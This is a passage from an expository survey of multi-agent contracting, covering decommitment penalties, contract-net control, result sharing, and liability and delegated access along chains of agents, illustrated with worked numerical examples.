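The choice of rule can therefore depend on practical matters. When both agents have offers good enough to leave for, the neither-pays rule requires no payments, deciding in turn requires one, and the both-pay rule requires two. An advantage of deciding in turn is that it always has exactly one equilibrium, while simultaneous decisions can have several.

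Simultaneous decisions are also hard to arrange over a network, because each agent has an incentive to wait for the other's message before answering. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the agents first exchange encrypted decisions. Each sends its key only after receiving the other's encrypted message, so neither can change its decision in response to the other's.

### When the advantage disappears

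A penalty only moves money from one agent to the other, so their total payoff rises only if the agent that leaves gains more than the other loses. Suppose the contractor turned down other work to take a job at 100. The manager then finds someone who will do the job for 70 and leaves the contract, which saves it 30 before the penalty. If the contractor can now earn only 20 elsewhere, it loses 80. Together, the two agents lose 50, whatever the penalty.

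Sandholm and Lesser analyse the case in which the contractor has a definite outside offer that expires before the manager decides whether to leave. They prove that leveled commitment brings no benefit if what the contractor can still earn after the offer expires is no more than the manager's average outside price in the cases where the manager leaves. Under that condition, no leveled contract can make a deal possible where a binding one was not, or improve on a binding contract for one agent without hurting the other.

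Mistaken beliefs can still make such a contract look attractive. In one example, a contractor gives up a guaranteed 55 for a contract that pays 60, which the manager can leave by paying a penalty of 10. If the manager leaves, the contractor receives only the penalty. The contractor believes the manager's outside price will be between 50 and 150, so it expects the manager to stay. The price is actually between 0 and 100, so the manager will leave half the time. On average, the contractor receives 35, since payments of 60 and 10 are equally likely.

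In this example, only the agent with the mistaken belief loses. When both agents' outside offers are uncertain, one agent's mistake can also hurt the other, because the mistake affects when that agent leaves the contract.

### Simulations and endless loops

The formal results concern two agents and one contract. In a larger network, an agent that leaves one contract may give others a reason to leave theirs, and this can go on forever.

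Suppose A, B and C can each work with one of the other two. A earns 10 with B and 6 with C, B earns 10 with C and 6 with A, and C earns 10 with A and 6 with B. If A and B have a contract, B leaves A for C. C then leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B, restoring the first contract. Each switch raises the departing agent's earnings from 6 to 10, so it still gains 3 after paying a penalty of 1. The agents therefore keep switching and may never do any work.

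The penalty could increase with time, measured by either a local clock for each contract or a global clock for the whole network. A local clock restarts whenever two agents make a new contract, so the penalty returns to 1. A global clock keeps running, so if the penalty rises by 1 after every switch, the fourth switch costs 4 and gains nothing, and the agents stop. *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents* (Andersson and Sandholm, 1998) found that a global clock prevented endless loops in simulations with agents that considered only their immediate gain, while a local clock could not guarantee this.

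Sandholm and Lesser also consider forbidding agents from renewing a contract they have left. Such a rule is hard to enforce, since two agents can always make a new contract with the same content.

Andersson and Sandholm compared several versions of leveled commitment with binding contracts, measuring the agents' total payoff, the computing time, and the number of contracts made and dropped. Leveled commitment produced significantly better results than binding contracts of the same type, but the differences among its versions were minor.

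Their later experiments, in *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000), used sequences of contracts and more types of agent. Some agents looked ahead, while myopic agents considered only the immediate effect. Some pursued their own payoff, while cooperative agents pursued the total. The best penalties in every setting were low but above zero. When penalties were low, self-interested myopic agents reached a higher total payoff sooner than cooperative myopic agents did, which the paper calls surprising. The size of the penalty mattered less for agents that looked ahead.

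The agents can also negotiate the penalty along with the price. An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, tested this in simulated markets with 2 to 20 managers and 2 to 20 contractors. Each manager had one task that it could do itself at a cost of 50 to 100, while a contractor could do it for 0 to 50. The program paired a manager and a contractor at random in each round, and each manager had between one and eight chances to negotiate. An and Lesser ran 100 cases for each combination of settings and divided the total cost by the lowest possible cost, so a perfect result would be 1:

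| Penalty | All agents myopic | All agents look ahead | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 | 3.25 |
| 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 | 3.26 |
| 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| 10% of the price | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 | 3.17 |
| Negotiated | 2.16 | 3.11 | 2.78 |

Results were worst with no penalty, when agents dropped four times as many contracts as with a penalty of 10. A penalty of 40 was somewhat worse than one of 20, which fits the earlier finding that moderate penalties work best. Even the best average was more than twice the lowest possible cost. An and Lesser explain that results were worse when one side of the market was much larger than the other. A lone manager facing ten contractors might first meet an expensive one, and the penalty could then keep the manager from switching to a cheaper one.

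Negotiated penalties did best in all three columns, but the myopic agents did not really bargain over them. Their managers used a formula that attached high penalties to low prices, and their contractors ignored the penalty when deciding whether to accept. A manager that could do its task itself for 80 would attach a penalty of 37.50 to a price of 20, but only 12.50 to a price of 60. The percentage rules instead gave the lowest-priced contracts the lowest penalties. For these agents, the experiment therefore shows that it helps to protect low-priced contracts with higher penalties, which a designer could require without negotiation. The managers that looked ahead searched for the best combination of price and penalty, so their results are better evidence for negotiation.

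### When a subcontractor leaves

Leveled commitment gives A another way to bid for M's job before it has secured S. In the earlier example, M pays 50, A's own half costs it 15, and S charges 30. If A wins and can hire S, it gains 5. If it can't find a subcontractor, it can leave the contract by paying M a penalty. If the penalty is 12 and S is the only possible subcontractor, A profits on average when S is free more than about 71 percent of the time.

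Now suppose A has hired S, and S's penalty for leaving A is 8. S accepts the other job at 45 and pays A the 8. A can hire the next cheapest subcontractor, U, for 40, or it can leave M, provided it hasn't started its own half of the work:

| A's choice | Calculation | A's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hire U | 50 − 15 − 40 + 8 | 3 |
| Leave M | 8 − 12 | −4 |

A hires U and makes 3 instead of 5, and M still gets its job done for 50. If U is also taken and the next subcontractor charges 60, A would lose 17 by hiring it. A does better to leave its contract with M and lose 4, which is the penalty it owes minus the one it received.

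A keeps the 8 from S whether or not it replaces S, so the 8 doesn't affect its choice. M's price leaves 35 for S's half, and A would owe 12 for leaving the contract, so A will replace S if it can do so for less than 47.

When A leaves, M receives 12 but has to pay 70 for another contractor, so the job costs it 58, or 8 more than planned. S gains 7 from its new job after paying the penalty, while A ends up 9 worse off than it expected. Together the three lose 10. S has no reason to consider M's loss, or the part of A's loss that the penalty doesn't cover. The theorems on leveled commitment compare the payoffs of the two parties to a contract, so they don't rule out harm to a third party.

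A low penalty at the top of the chain causes a different problem. If A owed M a penalty of only 4, it would make 4 by leaving M and 3 by hiring U, so it would leave even though U was available. M would then pay 70, less the 4 it received, for a job that should have cost 50, so A's gain of 1 would cost M 16.

M could ask for a penalty of 20, which would cover its loss, and A could ask S for the same. Neither M nor A would then lose money if the agent below it left. But S would no longer accept the offer of 45, since it would pay 20 to gain 15. If U is free, this is a waste, because S would gain 15 by leaving and A would lose only 10. If U isn't free, it's better for S to stay. A penalty fixed in advance is the same in both cases. With a single contract, M, A and S could at least take M's loss into account when setting S's penalty. Sandholm and colleagues extended their algorithms to contracts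 with more than two parties.

A may also have a reason not to tell M that S has left. If M might cancel the job for its own reasons, A can wait in case it can collect M's penalty instead of paying its own. Jennings's social conventions would require A to tell M at once, but a self-interested A gains by waiting, and M loses time it could have spent looking for a replacement.

### Collecting the penalty

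All of this assumes that an agent that leaves will pay the penalty. An agent working for an unknown company on another network might stop answering instead. If S disappeared without paying its penalty of 8, A's loss from leaving M would rise from 4 to 12.

Sandholm and Lesser addressed exchange without enforcement in a separate 1995 paper. Sandholm later built the approach into eMediator, an electronic commerce server with a planner that divides an exchange into small parts so that each agent risks only one part at a time.

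Suppose a job is worth 100 to a manager and costs the contractor 60, and the price is 80. If the contractor delivers everything at once, the manager can save 80 by not paying. If they divide the job into eight equal parts, the contractor delivers one part and waits for a payment of 10 before it delivers the next. After the first part, the manager could save 10 by not paying, but it would lose a gain of 2.50 on each of the seven remaining parts, a total of 17.50. The manager therefore does better to pay, as long as it expects the exchange to continue.

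This reasoning fails for the last part, since the manager has no further deliveries to lose by not paying. A contractor that foresees this won't deliver the last part, which removes the manager's reason to pay for the one before it, and so on back to the first. The agents therefore still need a reason to finish honestly, such as future business or a reputation, but it has to be worth only 10 to the manager, compared with 80 for a single delivery.

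Dividing the exchange into parts limits what an agent loses when its partner disappears, but it doesn't make the partner pay a penalty, since an agent that leaves has already decided to give up the remaining parts. To cover the penalty, each agent could leave a deposit with a third party they both trust. This ties up their money for the length of the contract, and in a chain of subcontracts every agent in the middle would need one deposit for the contract above it and another for the contract below.

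## What a manager can still control after handing a task on

A penalty or a deposit can compensate a manager whose contractor leaves, but it doesn't help when the contractor stays and does the wrong work or does poor work. To deal with that, the manager needs some control over the task after awarding it.

The word "control" has two meanings here. In the early papers on distributed problem solving, it usually means scheduling, which is deciding which piece of work happens next and which node does it. Davis and Smith treat this kind of control as a resource like data, which a network can keep in one place or spread across its nodes. Control can also mean direction, which is the power of a principal, or of a manager acting for it, to tell other agents what to do on its behalf and to stop them.

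A system can have one without the other. If a central assigner schedules every task but has no way to stop a node, its owner has little power of direction. In a contract net, no node schedules the whole network, yet a termination message from the top can end every contract below it. The main claims about the contract net divide as follows:

| Claim | Kind of control |
|---|---|
| Every node can accept and assign tasks, so no node becomes a bottleneck | Scheduling |
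| No single node's failure can completely block the negotiation | Scheduling |
| Good local choices may not add up to good behaviour overall | Scheduling |
| A manager monitors its contractor and can tell it to continue or stop | Direction |
| Ending a contract also ends its subcontracts | Direction |

So when Smith writes that control is distributed, he doesn't mean that nobody is in charge of a task.

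The early papers cover how a manager directs a contractor in much less detail than scheduling, probably because their nodes were built to cooperate. Smith's protocol lets a manager send information messages to a contractor during the work, but a procedure attached to the contract determines how the contractor responds. If manager A tells contractor B halfway through a mapping job to leave out the side roads, the message has the intended effect only if a programmer provided for that kind of change. A manager with termination messages can also stop the work.

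The limits of a central assigner are a reason to let nodes do their own scheduling. For this to produce good results, however, three conditions have to hold:

- The job divides into nearly independent parts.
- The tasks that each node ranks highest are the ones that the whole job needs.
- A manager can recognize a bad result.

### Whether the parts are independent

Smith and Davis both say that the contract net relies on fairly independent subtasks. Even if each subtask affects only a few others, a node has to know which ones, and Davis and Smith don't assume that anyone has a map of these connections. Twenty subtasks form 190 possible pairs. If each subtask affects two others, only 20 of those pairs might matter, but nodes that don't know which 20 can easily overlook one.

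The assumption of independence is in some tension with one of their reasons for using many problem solvers, a reason they call somewhat speculative. They suggest that some problems, such as the workings of a national economy or the operation of a large corporation, are too big to think about all at once and don't break easily into separate parts. Independence is least plausible for these problems.

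In *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving* (1989), Durfee, Lesser and Corkill imagine a house designed by separate expert programs for room layout, plumbing and wiring. Each program could finish its own part correctly and still produce a plan that doesn't fit the others. The paper suggests that the layout program quickly send out a rough plan of the kitchen, so that the other two know where in the room to concentrate.

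This kind of exchange is called **result sharing**, in which nodes help one another by passing on partial results. The contract net relies mainly on **task sharing**, in which a manager hands out a subtask and gets back an answer. Davis and Smith identify two situations in which result sharing is useful. In the first, faulty data has given nodes conflicting views, which they can resolve by comparing results. In the second, each subproblem is ambiguous on its own, even with perfect data. For example, one sensor node may be unable to tell whether a vehicle is a truck or a tractor, but if its neighbour has measured the vehicle's speed at 90 kilometres an hour, together they can conclude that it is a truck.

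Smith's information messages can carry such results, even between nodes that have no contract with each other, but Davis and Smith admit that they had not studied result sharing adequately. Result sharing also makes it harder for a manager to direct its contractors, because the manager may not know which unrequested results they have received or how those results have changed their work.

### When sensible local choices don't add up

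Researchers at the University of Massachusetts built networks that depended on result sharing, in which nodes with incomplete data exchanged tentative results until they reached a complete solution. Corkill and Lesser (1984), in *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, describe what went wrong when they tried this with a three-node version of Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program. Each node worked on part of an utterance and decided for itself what to do next and what to send.

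Some nodes found a good interpretation of their part early. They couldn't switch to a new problem, so they went on producing worse interpretations. Other nodes had noisy data and needed help to find the right answer. They often produced a wrong answer quickly and sent it out, which distracted the nodes working with better data.

The experiment didn't use a contract net, so it doesn't show that bidding fails. Bidding might have solved the first problem, since a node that had finished could have looked for another task. It's less clear that it would have solved the second, because a node with noisy data can win a contract and still be the first to return an answer, which may be wrong.

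Corkill and Lesser also object more generally that ordinary methods of task allocation assume the tasks need doing and look for a node to do each one. In the Massachusetts networks, many possible tasks were unnecessary, because another node had already done the same work or because the solution was developing in a different way. The network therefore had to decide which tasks were worth doing. Smith recognized this problem and called it focus, but bidders can't learn from a task announcement whether work elsewhere has made the task pointless.

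Their remedy was to give each node a role in an organization, a rough, long-lasting plan of who is responsible for what. Each node works out the details for itself. They built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed to try out different organizations. It simulates a network of nodes that identify and track vehicles from the sounds the vehicles make. A node's role specifies how important it is for that node to produce results about particular areas, times and types of vehicle, and to exchange results and goals with particular nodes. A separate setting determines how much weight the node gives to its role, to requests from other nodes, and to goals that arise from its own data.

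Suppose a node is responsible for the north of a region but picks up a strong signal from the south. It scores each task from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

| Task | Importance to its role | Interest of its own data | Score if the role counts for 50% | Score if the role counts for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process the north | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Process the south | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

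The node does its assigned work with the higher weight and follows the strong signal with the lower one. Following the signal is a mistake if another node is already covering the south, but it is the better choice if the node responsible for the south has failed, so no fixed weight is right in both cases.

An organization can also become outdated. Some workers may be overloaded while others are idle, or the node that combines their results may have too much to do. Corkill and Lesser wanted networks to detect these problems and reorganize themselves, for example by adding an intermediate level of nodes. In 1984 they were still studying how different organizations performed in different situations, so their paper is better evidence that these problems occur than that reorganizing fixes them. They expected that nodes with assigned roles would still need a way to balance work among themselves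 from moment to moment, and their testbed could also simulate negotiation like that used in the contract net.

A node can't learn from a fixed role what its neighbours are about to do. In a 1991 retrospective, Lesser describes moving from fixed organizational information to partial global planning, in which nodes develop such information as they work. He and Edmund Durfee designed it so that nodes exchange summaries of their plans. A node that sees how several plans fit together can then reorder its own work.

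Suppose node 1 has ten minutes of data on a vehicle and plans to process the oldest data first. Node 2 has only faint signals from the vehicle, which has just crossed into node 2's area. If node 1 knows what node 2 is trying to do, it can process the last minute first and tell node 2 where the vehicle crossed. Node 1 loses little by changing the order, and node 2 has a much smaller area to search. This joint plan is partial because neither node needs to know what the rest of the network is doing.

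Exchanging plans also takes time and messages, and it helps little when the nodes' tasks don't affect one another. In *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms*, Decker and Lesser (1995) start from the finding that no single organization or coordination mechanism is best in all environments. They therefore turned partial global planning into a set of separate mechanisms that designers could extend. In 2014, Lesser and Corkill argued that newer mathematical frameworks for coordination still overlooked behaviour that researchers had observed in experiments since the field's early years.

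### Prices and short-sighted awards

Prices can sometimes make local choices fit together without an organization or an exchange of plans. In Davis and Smith's example, managers A and B both prefer contractor X to contractor Y, but the best arrangement gives Y to A and X to B. Suppose the ratings measure value in a common unit, and X charges 0.3 while Y charges nothing:

| | Value of X minus its price | Value of Y minus its price | Choice |
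|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.8 | Y |
| Manager B | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.2 | X |

Each manager now makes the choice that is best overall without knowing the other's ratings. Any price difference between 0.1 and 0.6 has this effect. Walsh and Wellman (2011) apply the same principle to supply chains, in which agents need inputs from other agents and compete for scarce resources. If prices reach a competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand, the agents' locally best choices also produce the best overall outcome.

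Such prices may not exist when a manager needs several contractors together. Suppose manager A values contractors X and Y at 3 as a pair and at nothing separately, while manager B needs only one and values either at 2. The best arrangement gives both to A. But each would have to cost at least 2 to keep B from wanting it, and A won't pay 4 for a pair worth 3.

An award that is best now may also look poor when the next task arrives, a problem factories face constantly. In *Manufacturing Experience with the Contract Net* (1987), Parunak describes a factory control system that divided tasks through negotiation, much as the contract net does, and points out that factories differ from the protocol's earlier applications.

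A factory could make a short-sighted award even when each manager chooses the best bid it has. Suppose one machine can drill and mill, and another can only drill. A drilling job comes in, and the versatile machine wins it because it is slightly faster. A minute later a milling job comes in and has to wait an hour, while the drill-only machine stands idle.

The versatile machine could allow for this in its bid. If there is a 30 percent chance that a milling job will arrive during the hour, and the delay would cost 50, it should add 15 to its price for drilling. The simpler machine then wins unless it is much slower. But the versatile machine needs a forecast, which it can't get from its own queue. Davis and Smith were studying how nodes could use partial information about future tasks, but they thought some short-sighted choices were unavoidable when nobody knows which tasks will arise.

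Davis and Smith defend local control by arguing that the delays and crowded channels caused by consultation before every award might outweigh the gain from better matches. In the example with A and B, consultation is worthwhile only if these losses come to less than 0.5, the difference between the two assignments. They also point out that each node's list of announcements gives it some view of the work available across the network.

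Corkill and Lesser agree that networks should aim for acceptable performance, not the best possible. They borrow a comparison from the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who contrasted searching a haystack for its sharpest needle with searching for one sharp enough to sew with. The disagreement is about how much coordination an acceptable result requires. Local control is probably enough when tasks are separate and several contractors would do almost equally well, as in the queens problem. It is riskier when tasks affect one another or when a poor choice ties up a scarce contractor.

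### Silence and wrong answers

Smith writes that a manager can detect a contractor's failure and announce the task again. This is plausible for a contractor that has stopped working, because the manager knows which node has the task and can message it to see whether it replies. The manager also needs some idea of how long the work should take. Since the protocol sets no deadline for finishing, a missing report could mean that the contractor has failed, is busy with another contract, or has a hard task.

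A wrong answer is harder to detect because it can arrive on time, in the correct format and from a node that answers every message. The manager has to judge the content, which it can do in several ways.

A manager can check some answers more easily than others. In the eight-queens problem, it can test a finished board by checking all 28 pairs of queens. But if a contractor reports that a board with one queen leads to no solution, the manager would have to repeat the search or ask for a record of it. Similarly, a manager can confirm a vehicle reported on a traffic map by looking at the sensor data for one place, but it may have to examine the whole area to find one that the contractor missed.

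The manager can also compare results for neighbouring areas. If C's map shows a truck leaving the northern half of a district, D's map should show it entering the southern half at about the same time. This check takes little effort, but it finds only errors that affect the boundary.

A manager can also have two nodes do the same work. Durfee and colleagues suggest that nodes with overlapping sensors but different expertise interpret the same data and compare their conclusions. If each is wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. But if all their mistakes come from the same faulty sensor, both will still be wrong one time in ten, and they may agree on the wrong answer. When they disagree, the manager knows only that at least one of them is wrong. Durfee and colleagues also warn that a node shouldn't ignore important local evidence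 just because it conflicts with the majority view, which might be wrong.

How well a manager can judge an answer depends partly on why it handed the task over. A manager that was only short of time has the skill to check a sample of the work. One that lacked the expertise had the best reason to use a contractor, but it may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, so it needs information about how the contractor reached the answer. In the speech experiment, a warning that a hypothesis came from noisy data might have helped the other nodes decide how much to trust it.

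The timing of checks also matters. Suppose a task has ten parts that take ten minutes each, and the manager needs two minutes to check each part. If the contractor sends an interim report after every part and waits for permission to continue, the whole task takes 120 minutes instead of 100, but the manager catches a mistake in the second part after 24 minutes. If the contractor reports only at the end, it may spend another 80 minutes building on the mistake. The pauses are worthwhile if such mistakes are common and the manager can recognize them. If it can't, the checks only slow the work.

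## Who is answerable for a task that has been passed on

If a manager's checks miss a contractor's mistake, the mistake may harm a principal who has never heard of that contractor. Smith's division of roles, in which the manager monitors and the contractor does the work, leaves open who is to blame for a failure, whether a contractor needs permission to subcontract, and what the agents lower down owe the principal.

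Suppose principal P asks agent A to translate a confidential text by Friday. A passes the job to B, and B passes it to C. Each agent has promised whoever gave it the job that the text will stay secret. On Thursday C returns a good translation, which reaches P in time, but C also publishes the text on its website.

In Smith's terms, C was responsible for carrying out its contract with B, and A for carrying out its contract with P. Both statements are true, but P cannot tell from them who has to remedy the leak.

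### Causing the leak and being liable for it

In *Delegation of Obligations and Responsibility*, Ben Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues separate three things that the word "responsible" can mean:

- An agent is causally responsible for an event if its actions or its inaction contributed to the event. This doesn't imply any fault, and several agents can be causally responsible at once.
- An agent has functional responsibility if it has a duty to make sure that something happens, or doesn't happen, and others expect it to act on that duty itself.
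- An agent is liable if someone may blame it, penalize it or demand that it repair the damage.

Liability normally requires both a causal link and a broken duty:

liable for the leak = helped to cause the leak, and had a duty to prevent it

The duty must come from a source such as a contract, an order or a law. C posted the text after promising B to keep it secret, so C is liable to B. If B had forgotten to mention that the text was confidential, C would have caused the same leak without breaking a promise. P or B could then blame C only under another rule, such as a law against publishing other people's documents. Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues compare this with two shops on the same street. Each may reduce the other's income, but neither owes compensation unless it breaks the rules of commerce.

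It is harder to say whether A and B helped to cause the leak. C got the text from B, who got it from A, so on a broad view of causation everyone who passed it on contributed, including P. On a narrower view, only C caused the leak. Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues leave this basic causal link undefined, though they suggest that it could come in degrees. But they define causation by influence, in which one agent obliges another to bring something about and the other does so. B obliged C to translate the text, not to publish it, so B didn't cause the leak in this way.

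An agent can also be liable for someone else's actions, as employers sometimes are for their employees. If C worked for B, B might have to answer in C's place.

### Commitments between a debtor and a creditor

Listing the promises separately helps show who can complain to whom. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, describes a commitment as a relation with four parts. The debtor is the agent that owes something to another agent, the creditor. The discharge condition is what the debtor has to bring about. The context is the group whose rules apply and which can settle disputes between the two agents.

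The leak breaks C's commitment to B, B's to A, and A's to P. P therefore has a complaint against A, A against B, and B against C. P has no direct complaint against C, although C's promise was meant to protect P. In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh distinguishes the creditor from the beneficiary for cases like this. A shipper that promises a merchant to deliver a package to a customer is committed to the merchant, even though the customer gets the package.

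Singh lists six operations on commitments. The table applies them to A's commitment to deliver the translation:

| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | A commitment comes into being | A agrees to translate the text for P |
| Discharge | The debtor meets the condition | P receives the translation by Friday |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws, if the group's rules allow it | A tells P that it can't do the job |
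| Release | The creditor or the group lets the debtor off | P no longer needs the translation |
| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | B now owes P the translation, and A doesn't |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | A now owes the translation to P's business partner |

Each operation applies to one commitment at a time. If P releases A from the translation on Wednesday, A still has to keep the text secret.

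Cristiano Castelfranchi also treated commitments as relations between agents. As Singh describes it, Castelfranchi's account requires that the creditor wants the result, that both parties know this, and that the creditor accepts the commitment. Singh thinks this is too strict. A professor who mails a student an offer of a research post is committed as soon as she mails it, even if the student hasn't read it.

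If a commitment needs the creditor's acceptance, B can't take A's place without P's knowledge, because B owes P nothing until P agrees to deal with B. In Singh's version, B or the group can carry out the delegation, and P's consent is needed only if the group's rules require it. Without such a rule, P could find that A no longer owes it anything and that its new debtor is an agent it would not have chosen.

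### Replacing the first debtor or keeping it

In the translation case, A passed the job to B but was still bound by its promises to P, and B made its own promises to A. Kafalı and Torroni (2011), in *Diagnosing Commitments*, call this implicit delegation. They call it explicit delegation when the first commitment ends and a new debtor owes the same creditor. A contract net subcontract is implicit delegation because the contractor still has to report to its own manager.

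Kafalı and Torroni also describe weak forms of delegation, in which the new agent doesn't promise to do the work. For example, A might promise to pay B if B translates the text. If B ignores the job, it hasn't broken any commitment, but A will still break its own commitment on Friday.

They use the links between commitments to trace missed deadlines. In their example, a customer requests a credit card on day 1, and the bank has promised to deliver it by day 8. The bank doesn't confirm the request to its printing office until day 4. The office has three days to print the card and does so on day 7, and the courier then has until day 10 to deliver it. On day 9, the customer still has no card. The bank has broken its promise, but the office was on time and the courier isn't late yet. The bank caused the delay, because printing and delivery could take up to six days and it needed to confirm the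 request by day 2.

The same thing would happen if A waited until Wednesday and then gave B three days for the translation. P would have nothing on Friday, and A would have no grounds to complain about B.

Keeping or replacing the first debtor are not the only choices. Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues let an agent that delegates a task keep its liability, share it with the new agent or forward it. The choice at each step determines who may be liable to P:

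| When A delegates to B, liability is | When B delegates to C, liability is | Who may be liable to P |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | A |
| Shared | Kept | A and B |
| Shared | Shared | A, B and C |
| Shared | Forwarded | A and C |
| Forwarded | Forwarded | C |

An agent can pass on a task and remain liable for it. For example, a conference reviewer may ask a colleague to review a paper but still be liable to the conference if the review is late. An agent can also transfer liability for work it still does, as when a doctoral student helps a professor with a review after the professor has agreed to answer for it.

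Under the usual rule in contract law, an agent that delegates a duty remains liable for it unless the original contract provides for a substitute, according to LibreTexts' *Delegation of Duties*. The creditor can often pursue the new agent as well. P, as the creditor, would then have a claim against A, whatever A and B agreed between themselves, and possibly one against B.

Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues give a similar example from European privacy law. A company that collects personal data may hire a subcontractor to store it. Both must then keep the data secure, but the company may remain legally responsible to the people whose data it collected, who could sue it for a breach that the subcontractor caused.

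### Acting through another agent

*A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) builds on the old legal principle that whoever acts through another has acted himself. In this logic, if A is responsible for B being responsible for the translation, then both are responsible for the translation. The same rule applies to B and C. Delegation adds responsible agents without removing any, so A can make B responsible without P's consent but remains responsible itself.

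A also has to keep track of the job after passing it to B. Norman and Reed borrow the philosopher Charles Hamblin's idea of satisfying a request wholeheartedly. An agent does this if, from the moment it receives the request, it always has a plan for meeting it and acts on that plan. Asking B can be A's plan, but if B drops out, A needs another one.

The legal principle makes A and B responsible for the translation, which they asked for, but not in the same way for the publication, which nobody asked for. Norman and Reed discuss a more serious case, in which a consultant releases a psychiatric patient who goes home and murders his family. They argue that the consultant is responsible for making the murders possible, which might be negligence if the consultant knew of the danger, but that this differs from being responsible for murder. By the same reasoning, A and B are responsible for making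 the leak possible, and whether they were negligent depends on what they knew about the agents they sent the text to.

It also matters exactly what A promised. Norman and Reed distinguish not doing something oneself, ensuring that nobody does it, and ensuring that a situation doesn't arise:

| A's promise to P | Does C's publication break it? |
|---|---|
| "I won't publish the text" | No |
| "Nobody will publish the text" | Yes |
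| "The text won't become public" | Yes, and so would an accidental exposure |

The first promise is enough if A does all the work itself, but it gives P very little protection once A can pass the text on.

A similar gap appears when an agent gives a task to a group. Suppose a manager tells Alice and John that at least one of them must prepare a presentation, and neither does. If the instruction means only that Alice or John is responsible, John can say that he hasn't failed, because it might have been Alice's job, and Alice can say the same about him. Norman and Reed therefore make Alice and John each responsible for ensuring that at least one of them prepares the presentation.

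### Whether A needed permission

P may have chosen A because A is careful. Suppose A leaks one text in a hundred when it does the work itself, while B leaks ten in a hundred. If A passes half its jobs to B, A's customers will see 5.5 leaks per hundred jobs. From that figure alone, P can't tell whether to avoid A or just forbid it to pass work on. If P knows who did each job, it can see that forbidding this would reduce the rate to one in a hundred. But A shares the blame for B's leaks, since it keeps choosing B.

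Norman and Reed allow an agent to delegate further unless its instructions rule this out. Ruling it out is hard because an agent can delegate by giving an order, asking a favour or dropping a hint, so there is no single action to forbid. They solve this by adding a condition. If agent A is told to translate a text itself, A must be responsible for the translation and must not be responsible for any other agent's being responsible for it. A doesn't break the condition if another agent translates the text for reasons unrelated to A.

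Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues start from the opposite rule, forbidding any delegation that the contract doesn't allow. A permission can cover one step or the whole chain, and it can specify whether the agent may share or forward its liability. If P says nothing about delegation, A may pass the job on under Norman and Reed's rule but not under this one. The stricter rule seems safer for a confidential text, because each new agent could leak it.

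The stricter rule is awkward when P lets A delegate but doesn't let B do so. B's attempt to delegate to C is then invalid, and C acquires no obligation under P's contract even though it still has the text. B remains bound, but P or B would need a separate agreement or a law to hold C to account.

### Passing access from one AI agent to the next

LLM agents often need access to a principal's files, and how they pass on that access affects what the principal can find out later. Many systems use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The program receives a token, which it presents with each request. According to O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?*, OAuth was designed for a person who clicks "Allow" and a single program that receives the token. When agent A gives part of a task to B, and B starts C, B and C each either reuse the original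 token or have none.

Both outcomes are bad for P. If C uses A's token, C may be able to open P's other files, and the file server may record C's requests as A's. If B copies the text into a message to C, the server has no record of C.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, lists features that delegated access should have. An agent should be able to pass on only part of its permissions, delegate a permission it received from someone else, and revoke it later. Each delegation should also have a responsible party. In the translation case, A could give B access to this one file, and B could give C the same access under C's own name. P would then know whom to ask about the leak and could cut off C's access. P couldn't take back a copy C had already made, and permission to read a file doesn't control what C does with the contents.

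A valid pass can also let in the wrong agent or let an agent in at the wrong time. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* deals with failures of authority in systems that are working as designed. It proposes that systems check an agent's authority during the work, in addition to checking its credentials. For example, if P called off the translation on Wednesday, C's pass might still be valid until Friday. A system that checked C's authority on Thursday could refuse its request because the job had ended. This would have prevented the leak only if C hadn't yet opened the text. The proposal also calls for common rules for deciding when authority has ended, which don't yet exist.

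### What a record of the chain leaves open

Even a complete and reliable record that P delegated to A, A to B, and B to C wouldn't settle who was at fault. The same chain fits each of these cases:

| Facts | Obligations broken |
|---|---|
| Everyone promised that the text would stay secret | C's to B, B's to A, and A's to P |
| B didn't tell C that the text was confidential | B's to A, and A's to P |
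| A promised P only that it wouldn't publish the text itself | C's to B, and B's to A |
| P had forbidden A to pass the text on | All three secrecy promises, and A's duty to P not to share the text, which A broke before the leak |
| P never said that the text was confidential, and nobody promised secrecy | None, unless a law or general rule protected the text |

The record is still useful, since without it P might not be able to find C and ask it to take the text down. A fuller record that included the terms of each contract could show which of these five cases had occurred, but not how careful each agent had been. A might have chosen B after a hundred jobs without a leak, or because B was the cheapest. B might have overlooked a notice on C's website saying that C publishes everything it translates.

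Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues also ask whether a liable agent could have prevented the violation, but they leave the question for later work. If A didn't know that C existed, it couldn't have stopped C on Thursday. But it could have asked B on Monday whether B planned to do the work itself.

P needs a standard for judging A's care. In his later essay, Singh gives the example of a nurse who treats a patient with apparent heart failure. If the nurse gives the recommended drug in the right dose, he has acted correctly even if the patient dies, though people may expect more of a cardiologist. A translation service could likewise require its agents to get written consent before sharing a confidential text, and a record could show whether A had done so. Agents from different companies may not belong to any organization that can set such a rule, in which case P has to put the rule in the contract.

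## How failures and overload spread through chains of contracts

The links between managers and contractors also affect how far failures and delays spread during a job. A **cascade** is a failure or delay at one node that causes other nodes to fail or become overloaded.

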